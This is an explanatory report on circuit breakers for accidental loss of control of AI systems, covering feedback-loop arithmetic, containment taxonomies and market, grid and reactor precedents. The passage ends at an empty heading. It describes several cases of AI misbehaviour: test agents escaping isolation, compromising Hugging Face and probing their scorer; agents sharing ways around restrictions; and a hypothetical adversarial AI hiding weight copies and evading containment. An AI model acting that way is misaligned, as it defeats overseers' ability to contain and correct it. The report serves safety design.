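# Circuit breakers for accidental loss of control of AI systems

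## What is a circuit breaker for AI, and what is accidental loss of control?

A circuit breaker is a mechanism that automatically stops or slows a process when a measured quantity passes a limit, and lets people restart it after examining what went wrong. The name comes from electrical wiring, where a breaker disconnects a circuit before excessive current overheats the cables. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors use similar mechanisms. AI safety researchers now propose them for AI agents, which are systems that run a language model in a loop of planning, acting and observing. These agents use tools such as browsers, payment services and code, often without a person approving each step.

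*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example of the problem a circuit breaker is meant to address. In a market such as household energy or insurance, a few sellers offer similar services, and many consumers let AI agents choose between them. When one seller lowers its price slightly, the agents all switch to it at once. Swamped with new demand, the seller raises its price, so the agents move to whichever rival is now cheapest, and that rival then raises its price too. Customers end up switching providers faster than the sellers' staff could properly review their prices.

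The problem in this market comes from a feedback loop, even though no agent has disobeyed its owner. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input and, in harmful cases, amplifies itself. Here, the agents' switching changes the price, and the new price causes more switching. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would slow the loop and give sellers and regulators time to react. They also suggest monitoring the whole marketplace for correlated switching, with an automatic pause or rate limit when the correlation gets too high. This monitoring scheme is a circuit breaker, and the level of correlation at which it acts is its trip point. It would have to sit in the market's shared infrastructure, since no single seller or household sees the whole pattern.

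### How a breaker differs from other ways of stopping

Lawmakers mostly think of stopping AI as using a kill switch. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects that this view reduces stopping to the single technical act of switching a machine off, which hides the questions of who may stop it, on what evidence, and when it may run again.

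A kill switch in the ordinary sense also works only if somebody uses it. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A circuit breaker acts on a measurement, so it doesn't depend on a bystander. It also includes a way to return to normal operation. But somebody has to choose the measurement and the limit beforehand, so people must still answer Perez's questions about authority and evidence, and they must do so before they know what the emergency will look like.

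A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent may take in a given time. It applies at all times, whereas a circuit breaker acts only when its trip point is reached. The two are easy to combine. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes sandboxed economies for AI agents, describes a tiered breaker whose mildest response is to raise transaction costs or rate-limit the fastest agents, and whose most severe is to pause all nonessential agent activity. Triggers would include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents monopolizing a resource. After a halt, the anomaly would be analyzed, and full operation would resume only once it had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

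A circuit breaker is different from a planned pause in AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capabilities. Perez points out that these proposals concern how fast companies develop new capabilities and leave open how to stop a system that is already running. A circuit breaker deals with the running system and doesn't settle whether a company should train the next one.

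"Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated training method that blocks harmful outputs from a model.

### What counts as loss of control

The case for breakers rests on the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The shopping agents fall well short of this, because the marketplace could suspend them for an afternoon and the damage would be limited to some bad tariffs and annoyed customers. A similar loop would meet the definition only if suspending the agents did great harm in itself, or if the loop had already drained something that nobody can refill quickly, such as the liquidity of a financial system.

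IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses a different definition, in which loss of control means that models diverge from their authorised constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired results. This can happen with one operator and one model. The shopping agents still do not meet this definition, however volatile the market becomes, because each of them stays within its instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that humans can lose it through disruption by AI alone, without any AI gaining control. On that view, a household that can no longer keep a stable energy contract has already lost a little control, and the question is how much and at what level.

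Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed the definitions in the literature and found no consensus, even on whether control can be regained once lost. They instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A circuit breaker could plausibly help with the first two, but it could not undo a permanent loss. Stix and colleagues also argue that misalignment, a conflict between a system's goals and what people intend, is only one possible trigger. What they call pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, because it is hard to rule them out in advance.

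That is a reason to treat accidents separately, but much of the literature does not. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word "active" for cases in which AI systems undermine oversight, and its chapter on loss of control covers only those. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which broad reliance on AI for decisions erodes human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews only power-seeking systems and excludes AI that is merely unpredictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a broader range of scenarios, from accidental to intentional and from one AI system to many.

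Passive loss of control comes from dependence. Accidental loss of control is broader and can also come from speed or interaction, as long as no AI system aims to cause it. Adversarial loss of control occurs when a system works to undermine human control.

### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

The pairing of circuit breakers with accidental loss of control comes from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a May 2026 framework for responding after control is lost. The framework adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* and uses its wording to separate scenarios where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is pointless, and the only useful work is to harden systems beforehand so that regaining control would be extremely costly instead. One example is an autonomous robot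 that stops working unless infrastructure under human control periodically renews its authorisation, with a check in hardware that software cannot override. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan that begins with containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading or continuing before anyone removes its cause. The framework then divides these extremely costly scenarios into accidental and adversarial.

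He also grades incidents by how much critical infrastructure it is worth restricting to contain them. Class 0 justifies no serious restriction, and the response stays within a single facility, such as one data centre. Class 1 justifies switching off computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting network connections or disabling robots. Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, up to electricity generation. He expects this would harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. To move up a class, an incident should cause roughly as much harm as the measures in the higher class would.

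The classes do not quite fit the definition. Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can easily end without outside help, yet Gruetzemacher says that incidents of every class can count as extremely costly to regain control from. The most plausible reading is that the cost may come from damage done before the incident ends. He imagines an agent that spreads malware through many unknown software flaws until its developer detects and terminates it. The repairs may take a very long time even though a single action ends the incident.

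He argues that circuit breakers suit accidents because an accident consists of dynamics that are too fast or too tightly coupled, and breaking the coupling stops them. Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one component forces changes in others. A device that is already in place, acts by itself and resets quickly is then the right tool, since people can disconnect first, then investigate and reconnect.

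An adversarial AI system can adapt to attempts to contain it. Gruetzemacher describes one that has hidden copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on scattered consumer devices, together with a small program that watches the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax their measures. A quick reset would let such a system restart. He therefore assigns adversarial cases to escalatory measures, which are containment steps that an authority orders deliberately and keeps in place until it has verified that the threat is gone. These measures follow the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy. Each step, from isolating one system to shutting down infrastructure, needs approval at a higher level than the one before.

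He adds the practical reason that breakers resemble equipment markets, grids and reactors already have, so institutions could install them now with fairly little political difficulty, while escalatory measures need authorisation at the level of national security. This is convincing for a cut-off inside one company, but less so for simultaneous shutdowns across several countries, which he also lists as breakers. He writes that breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, and he allows them there only with extreme thresholds. Yet his summary table gives international shutdowns as the standard Class 2 response to an accident. He wants breakers at every scale to be fail-safe, so that a compromised breaker leaves the system disconnected rather than running.

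### Four accidental scenarios

Gruetzemacher uses two axes to decide how strong the response to an accident should be. One combines speed and coupling. The other is entrenchment, or how deeply other systems and institutions depend on the AI, and so how much harm stopping it would do.

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High speed and coupling** | Cascade event | Emergent autonomous dynamics |
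| **Low speed and coupling** | Degraded oversight, still easily reversed ("sub-LOC") | Slow capture |

A cascade event is a feedback loop or spreading failure among many AI systems that moves too fast for human oversight, without any of them intending it. He compares it to a flash crash in financial markets, and the shopping agents are a milder, similar case. Circuit breakers are well suited to cascade events because people can't react in time and little else depends on the process, so stopping it automatically does more good than harm.

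Gruetzemacher describes cascades as running across "loosely coupled" AI systems, although he puts them at the end of the axis where coupling is supposed to be high. The shopping market suggests a way to reconcile the two. Its agents are loosely connected organisationally, with different owners, no contract with one another and no direct channel of communication, but their effects are tightly coupled because they all react at once to the same price. Reid and colleagues call such links "substrate coupling", in which agents affect each other through a shared environment or by using each other's outputs as inputs. If that is what Gruetzemacher means, the slip in wording matters for design, because an engineer who looked only for direct connections between agents would find none to cut.

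In emergent autonomous dynamics, AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure begin to coordinate or reinforce one another's behaviour. The result looks like hostile action, although it arises from complexity. These dynamics develop as fast as a cascade, and the systems involved are deeply entrenched. An automatic cut is still fast enough, but it also takes down services that people rely on. The resemblance to an attack makes things worse because people are more likely to respond in the wrong way.

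In slow capture, institutions across critical sectors come to depend on AI over several years, people lose their skills, and oversight weakens until nobody can meaningfully take the decisions back. Gruetzemacher classifies this as accidental, so under his own rule it is a case for circuit breakers. But there is no sudden surge for a breaker to detect, and the dependence remains after the connection is cut.

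He uses "sub-LOC" for degraded oversight or partial failures of autonomy that leave a straightforward path back to full control. These cases, which include the shopping market as Reid and colleagues describe it, strictly fall outside the definition of loss of control. They still matter because a breaker that trips at this stage interrupts very little.

Real events may have both accidental and adversarial features. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They escaped to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators whom Perez cites concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the automated scorer that graded them. The unplanned coordination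 fits Gruetzemacher's description of an accident, but escaping the test environment and evading the scorer look adversarial. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anyone choosing between a breaker and an escalatory measure at the time would therefore not have known what they were facing.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two categories can overlap. His framework does not cover detection and verification, the stages at which responders would have to tell an accident from an adversary, and he calls the distinction between breakers and escalatory measures underdeveloped. The framework is a recent proposal by a single author. Its central premise is that accidental dynamics stop once the coupling is broken, and this rests on analogy with markets, power grids and reactors rather than on tests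 with AI systems.

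## How do feedback loops outrun people, and why does cutting connections stop them?

Gruetzemacher claims that accidental dynamics "cease when systemic coupling is broken", but whether they do depends on how the loop grows and what the breaker cuts. The idea that coupling makes accidents likely comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called such accidents "normal" because certain systems are almost bound to have them if they run for long enough.

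### Normal accidents

Perrow attributed the Three Mile Island accident to several small faults and human errors, each harmless alone, that interacted in a way that bypassed the plant's safety measures. He then classified technologies by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is loose or tight. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and operators get only indirect or ambiguous feedback. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to intervene.

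Railways are tightly coupled, but their interactions are mostly linear, so it is easy to predict how a stopped train will affect the trains behind it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so if a professor can't teach, the university finds a replacement. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and this combination makes systems prone to unpredictable accidents.

Complexity keeps people from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work it out. A circuit breaker temporarily loosens the coupling so that people have time to investigate, but it doesn't reduce the complexity. It is also one more component that can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened despite the plant's safety devices.

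Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied this scheme to AI. They judged the models of the time to be complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten, and this had already begun in one of their examples, where children ordered toys through a voice assistant connected to a parent's credit card. Agents that hold payment details, call other services and answer one another's messages have since tightened coupling considerably. For a self-driving car combined with a language model, Bianchi and colleagues suggested a confirmation screen, so that an operation waits until the user approves it. This lowers coupling but requires a person's attention at every step.

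Perrow's scheme helps engineers decide which systems to worry about, but it is not quantitative. A disturbance can grow in one complex, tightly coupled system and fade in another, and engineers can express that difference as a number.

### The arithmetic of a loop

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further actions that one action sets off. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. R equals the number of contacts an action makes multiplied by the chance that a contact triggers another action. If a loop starts with A actions, the expected number after n cycles is A × Rⁿ, so activity grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1.

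In an invented example, a large population of agents runs in cycles of 5 seconds. Each action reaches 6 other agents, and each of those has a 0.2 chance of responding with an action of its own, so R is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A disturbance sets off 100 actions in one cycle, and an alarm sounds once activity passes 1,000 actions per cycle.

| Time since the disturbance | Event | Actions in that cycle |
|---|---|---|
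| 0 | Disturbance | 100 |
| 65 seconds (cycle 13) | Activity passes the alarm level | about 1,070 |
| 75 seconds (cycle 15) | A breaker acts, two cycles after the alarm | about 1,540 |
| 6 minutes 5 seconds (cycle 73) | A person acts, five minutes after the alarm | about 60 million |

Suppose the breaker cuts a third of the contacts, from 6 to 4. R falls to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so each cycle has a fifth fewer actions than the one before. After 33 more cycles, or 2 minutes 45 seconds, the expected number of actions per cycle is below one, although every agent is still running and two thirds of the connections still work. A partial cut is enough because the loop continues only while R is at least 1. The breaker has to remove more than 1 − 1/R of the contacts, where R is the value before the cut. Here R was 1.2, so that share is one sixth.

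Total activity also stays small. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the derivatives exchange CME, gives the formula for trading events: when R is below 1, one event leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) events, including itself. At R = 0.8 that makes 5, so the 1,540 actions under way when the breaker trips lead to about 7,700 in all. If the person makes the same cut five minutes after the alarm, the activity takes just under seven minutes to die out, and the agents carry out about 300 million actions in the meantime.

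A real loop would probably never reach 60 million actions per cycle, because the agents would run out of budget, the servers would reach capacity, or the thing the agents were competing for would be gone. In a serious incident, reaching one of these limits may itself be the damage. A loop can also die out by chance, especially at the start, even when R is above 1. If the contacts respond independently, a single stray action in this example dies out about 63% of the time, but growth is practically certain with a hundred actions at once.

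### Why people arrive too late

Safety engineers have a method for working out why the person in this example fails. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a human or automatic controller fails to keep a process within safe limits. The associated technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), examines each part of the control loop for ways it could go wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They stress that a system may become hazardous even when every AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it to. The shopping agents that all switch supplier at once are an example.

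In a feedback loop, sensors measure the state of the process, the controller compares the measurements with its model of the process, and actuators carry out its commands. Each part can add delay. Chin and colleagues divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. They list lagging indicators, actions at the wrong time and too little time to react among the ways people lose control.

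When activity grows by a fixed percentage per cycle, every delay multiplies it. Suppose the operator's dashboard in the example runs one minute behind. Activity grows about ninefold in that minute, which is 12 cycles, so when the dashboard shows 1,000 actions, the agents are at about 9,000. If the operator then spends three minutes on the phone agreeing what to do, activity grows by a further factor of about 700. A breaker avoids the delay of the phone call because its designers decided beforehand what it should do. But it still needs a sensor, and if that sensor also lagged by one minute, activity would reach nearly 14,000 actions before the breaker tripped, instead of 1,540.

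Barrett and colleagues analyze a simple loop with one controller. They have not yet extended the analysis to systems with several AI agents or with no single controller, where cascades are most likely. The reasoning about delay carries over fairly easily, but in a market of independently owned agents it is often unclear who the controller is supposed to be.

A breaker that measured R directly could in principle trip before the number of actions became alarming, but R is hard to measure. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) examines a common statistical model of events that trigger further events. Analysts usually fit this model on the assumption that R stays constant and below 1. In real systems R can briefly exceed 1, as it appears to do in the first minutes or hours of some cascades of reposts on social media. If a record contains such an episode, with R at 1.35 for instance,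 the standard fit returns a value just below 1. The analyst then misses the episode and concludes that the system is stable but always close to runaway growth.

### Ways to loosen coupling

Removing any link reduces contact between agents, but some links matter far more than others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread through teams of language-model agents. Its equation implies that errors grow when β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is how readily an agent adopts an error from another, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and ρ is the network's spectral radius, a measure of connectedness that gives extra weight to hubs. A hundred agents in a ring, each with two neighbours, have a spectral radius of 2. If the same hundred agents instead all talk to one central coordinator and not to each other, the network has just as many links but a spectral radius of 10. This fits the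 study's observations, in which errors quickly saturated teams that were highly connected or relied on a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. A breaker on the coordinator's connections may therefore avoid the need for cuts throughout the network.

Withholding permissions can also be enough. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) considers agents that create further agents. If each agent creates an average of m candidates in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and each candidate has probability s of receiving authority to act, then the relevant R is m × s. If each agent creates 20 candidates and only 4% of them receive authority, R is 0.8 and the expected number of agents with authority is 5, including the original. A breaker could stop granting authority while letting the agents keep multiplying in the sandbox.

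Slower links give people more time to act but leave R unchanged. If each cycle in the example took a minute instead of five seconds, activity would still grow by a fifth per cycle but would take 13 minutes to set off the alarm. A person who acted five minutes after that would face about 2,700 actions rather than 60 million. The compulsory delay that Reid and colleagues propose for shopping agents works this way. Such a delay also slows every legitimate transaction, and it does not stop the loop by itself.

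Compartments confine a loop to one part of the system only if they are actually isolated from each other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes collective loss of control as an epidemic. One agent deviates by accident, others encounter its plan and adopt it, and the chain ends if agents correct themselves or somebody isolates them. The researchers audited 14 deployments in which agents work on separate tasks in parallel, checking whether agents could make unintended contact. In one of them, mini-SWE-agent, each agent has its own container, an isolated software environment, but the containers share a default network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read three freshly generated markers from it in another, so an operator could not have relied on the separate containers as compartments. A similar attempt failed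 in Harbor, a deployment that gives each project its own network. No AI model took part in these probes, so they show that a path exists but not whether agents would find it.

Using a mix of models lowers the chance that a contact triggers an action. If half of the agents in the example ran on a model that ignored the trigger, the average chance would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and R to 0.6, without cutting any connections. It is less clear how much diversity would help in practice. Wu and colleagues gave agents a partly completed task in which a modified Qwen model had already started on a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of the partly completed ones. The wide range suggests that the choice of model matters. But even at 40%, an affected agent would need to reach only three others for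 R to exceed 1, if each agent that adopted the plan also passed it on. The test may overstate the danger, because the plan appeared to be part of the agents' own earlier work, and they might be less likely to follow a plan sent by another agent.

### When cutting connections is not enough

A breaker fails if R stays above 1 after the cut. If each action in the example had reached 15 agents instead of 6, R would have been 3. Cutting a third of the contacts would then have left R at 2, and activity would still have doubled every five seconds. Designers who don't know R in advance can't know what share to cut, so they have a reason to cut everything, or to cut again if activity is still rising a few cycles later. They may also miss some of the links, such as the shared price that connects the shopping agents.

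Stored work can also keep a loop going. Engineers in distributed computing call this a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a failure whose effects persist after the original fault has gone. Such failures are rare, but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. The classic example is a retry storm. Clients that get no answer in time resend their requests, and the extra requests slow the server down, so more clients time out and retry.

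In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step. Clients normally sent 30 new requests per step and repeated unanswered ones every four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge. After a more severe one, the backlog kept growing even after new demand fell below capacity, because the server was using capacity on repeats of requests it had already served. Each part behaves sensibly on its own, but their interaction causes the failure. Making clients wait progressively longer between retries removed the failure in this case. Giving original requests priority over repeats can work even better, since it avoids the extra waiting.

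These failures offer some support for Gruetzemacher's claim. According to the incident reports that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, only drastic steps such as restarting the system or disabling communication end a metastable failure. Cutting a connection therefore works, but only if that connection sustains the loop.

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show how retries can keep a service overloaded after a surge in demand has ended. They ran language models on vLLM, a program that serves models to many users at once. Requests arrived at 0.6 times its capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a request after two minutes and, when retries were on, tried again up to three times. On the model they studied most closely, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge when retries were off. With retries on, vLLM delivered no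 responses to requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge, because sending every request four times raises demand from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity.

Cancelling work for which no client was still waiting did not restore service in any of Zhang and Wang's runs. Clients received answers to only 12–38% of the requests that arrived after the surge. Retries had typically waited so long that they expired less than half a second after vLLM started on them, so it kept beginning work that it would soon abandon. Cancellation ended individual tasks but did not stop clients from retrying, which kept the loop going. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, although many requests from the surge itself never got an answer. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress for the same request did better, and all the requests from the surge were answered, some of them late.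 vLLM's own counter missed between a third and a half of the prompt text it had processed, so a breaker that relied on that counter would have received a reading that was far too low.

A breaker that stops AI agents' current tasks may therefore leave behind a queue of requests that restarts them. The breaker would also have to hold back retries, and somebody would have to deal with the queue before reconnecting the agents.

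Dropping requests featured in more than 55% of documented recoveries from metastable failure, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that a system already in this state cannot drop them without outside intervention. The retry limit in Zhang and Wang's experiment dropped requests automatically, but it was in place before the surge began, which favours installing breakers early. The paper's stronger objection is that software circuit breakers use timeouts to decide when to open and close, and timeouts are what produce retries.

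Finally, a common cause can act on every part at once. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* models some events as triggered by earlier ones and others as arriving from outside at a background rate μ. If R, the average number of events that each event directly triggers, is below 1, the long-run rate of events is μ/(1 − R). Cutting every link reduces R to zero but leaves μ unchanged. Suppose a faulty update leads ten thousand copies of a model to delete the same kind of file. The copies act alike without any contact, so separating them does not stop the deletions. Running several different models would limit the harm, since one update would not reach them all. Once the deletions have begun, the breaker has to cut off the copies' access to the files.

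It can be hard to tell a common cause from contagion. Wu and colleagues cannot say whether the OpenAI agents that gathered on an unauthorised message board in July 2026 learned of it from one another or whether shared inputs led each of them there separately.

Gruetzemacher partly allows for this, writing that removing the threat after a breaker has tripped may be as simple as shutting down a coordination mechanism or far more difficult, even when the incident is an accident. His claim that the dynamics cease is sound if the cut brings R below 1, no stored work restarts the loop, and no common cause is driving the activity from outside. Designers would have to check these conditions for each system, because they may not hold even when the loss of control is accidental.

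### Loops observed among AI agents

Researchers have so far documented only small loops among AI agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, access to a computer's command line and a chat server, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Their study of looping began with a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

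The researchers next tried to create a loop on purpose. They asked one agent to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and it stopped properly after about three minutes. They then asked it to monitor a file that its own checks would alter. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another attempt, an agent mistook its own messages for a twin's, but the confusion ended after about six minutes. The simplest attempt produced a lasting loop. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process).

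In that exchange each message triggered roughly one reply, so R was about 1, and the loop neither grew nor died out. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, too few to trip a breaker designed to detect surges, but a limit on the number of turns would have stopped it. Disconnecting the agents would have left behind a scheduled job that one of them had set up to check indefinitely for new messages from the other. The researchers started this loop deliberately, so it doesn't show how often agents fall into loops unprompted. However, Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and spiralling token use across seven frameworks for running several agents together.

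Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave feedback loops far more room to grow. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but cautions that data from such a new platform should be interpreted carefully. Gruetzemacher cites Moltbook as a good example of emergent coordination.

Studies of Moltbook's early activity make it look much tamer. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) examined about 223,000 comments from the first week. Most never received a direct reply, and the replies that came usually arrived within seconds. Many agents responded to an opening post but few responded to each other, whereas threads in a comparison sample from Reddit ran much deeper. This suggests that R among comments was below 1. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes parallel reactions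 rather than sustained conversation. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that interactions grew with network size at about the same rate as in human networks, with no sign of artificial amplification.

All this is weaker evidence against runaway loops on Moltbook than it looks, because, as Eziz notes, the platform's ranking of posts or throttling by moderators could produce the same pattern. If so, something like a circuit breaker may already have been operating. Also, when many agents react to the same post, their behavior is more like the result of a common cause than a chain reaction, so blocking replies between agents would do little to stop it.

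A more troubling case involves a public wiki. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its revision history that found about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems, including exchanges of answers and of ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. But nobody can calculate R without knowing how many posts led another agent to act, which the count doesn't show. Wu and colleagues also say that their experiments do not demonstrate a cascade that spreads from agent to agent on its own.

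## What have automatic halts achieved in markets, power grids and reactors?

The loops documented so far among AI agents are too small to test a breaker, so the evidence that automatic halts work comes from older industries. Gruetzemacher cites three precedents, which stop different things, although he presents them as applications of one principle. The rule that halts US share trading in a steep fall stops trades that people still want to make. The automatic disconnections that protect power grids cut off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest. The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction itself.

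### Market-wide halts in the United States

US exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an information page for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. From 3:25 p.m. onwards, only the 20% limit applies. A 20% fall also ends the day's trading in futures and options on US share indices, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from CME Group, which runs the main US futures exchange. Without that rule, investors who could no longer sell shares could sell futures instead, and the panic would continue in the futures market.

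Regulators have changed the trip points several times. In 1998 they approved wider ones because the existing breakers seemed to cut off trading too quickly and might cause panic selling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. At the time, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped for half an hour when the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. The new first trigger was a fall of 10%, or about 900 points, so 350 points was a fall of only about 4%. Nobody had chosen to make the breaker so sensitive; the index had risen while the limit stayed at a fixed number of points. Regulators lowered the triggers to their present levels after a crash in May 2010, when the market fell by more than 9% without tripping the market-wide breaker.

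The present breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time the index had fallen 7%, and it never reached the 13% limit. On the first three days, however, it closed lower than it had been when trading stopped, and on 16 March it closed down 12%. The exchanges reviewed the halts at the request of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it.

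Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock. A pause can interrupt contagion, in which selling triggers more selling, but it doesn't remove a common cause. If investors sell because a pandemic has made companies less valuable, they will still have that reason 15 minutes later. March 2020 probably involved both contagion and a common cause, so it is a poor test of what the breaker achieved.

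### The flash crash of May 2010

A much shorter halt gives better evidence. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken the company more than five hours.

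The algorithm became part of a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them. Their trading raised the volume, and because the algorithm set its pace by volume, it sold faster. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes this sequence in its executive summary, which is reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). In one period of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7% in about the same time, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

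At 2:45:28 p.m. a mechanism called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that Stop Logic acts when such a chain would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over half a percent. It therefore acts before the price moves that far, whereas the market-wide breaker acts only after the index has fallen. During the pause traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carries out no trades. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

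When the E-mini reopened, its price stabilised and soon began to recover. The fund's algorithm was still selling and had more than half of its contracts left to sell, so the pause worked without removing the selling that had started the crash. This is some of the best support for Gruetzemacher's claim that accidental dynamics stop when a breaker cuts the coupling, but it is only one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that Stop Logic had tripped several times in E-mini trading under similar conditions during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

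While the futures market recovered, individual shares continued to crash. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their systems when prices moved beyond set limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned cautiously, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Each pause made sense for the firm that had installed it, but together they removed the buyers everyone else depended on. Sell orders met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a penny. In 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening.

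The NYSE may have contributed to this too. Its system slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move to give buyers time to arrive. The slowdown applied only on the NYSE, so other exchanges kept trading the share at full speed. Some market participants told the regulators that the slowdown had made the falls worse, because orders moved to places with even fewer buyers. Others believed it had attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC staff left the question open in their preliminary report.

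### Repeated halts in August 2015

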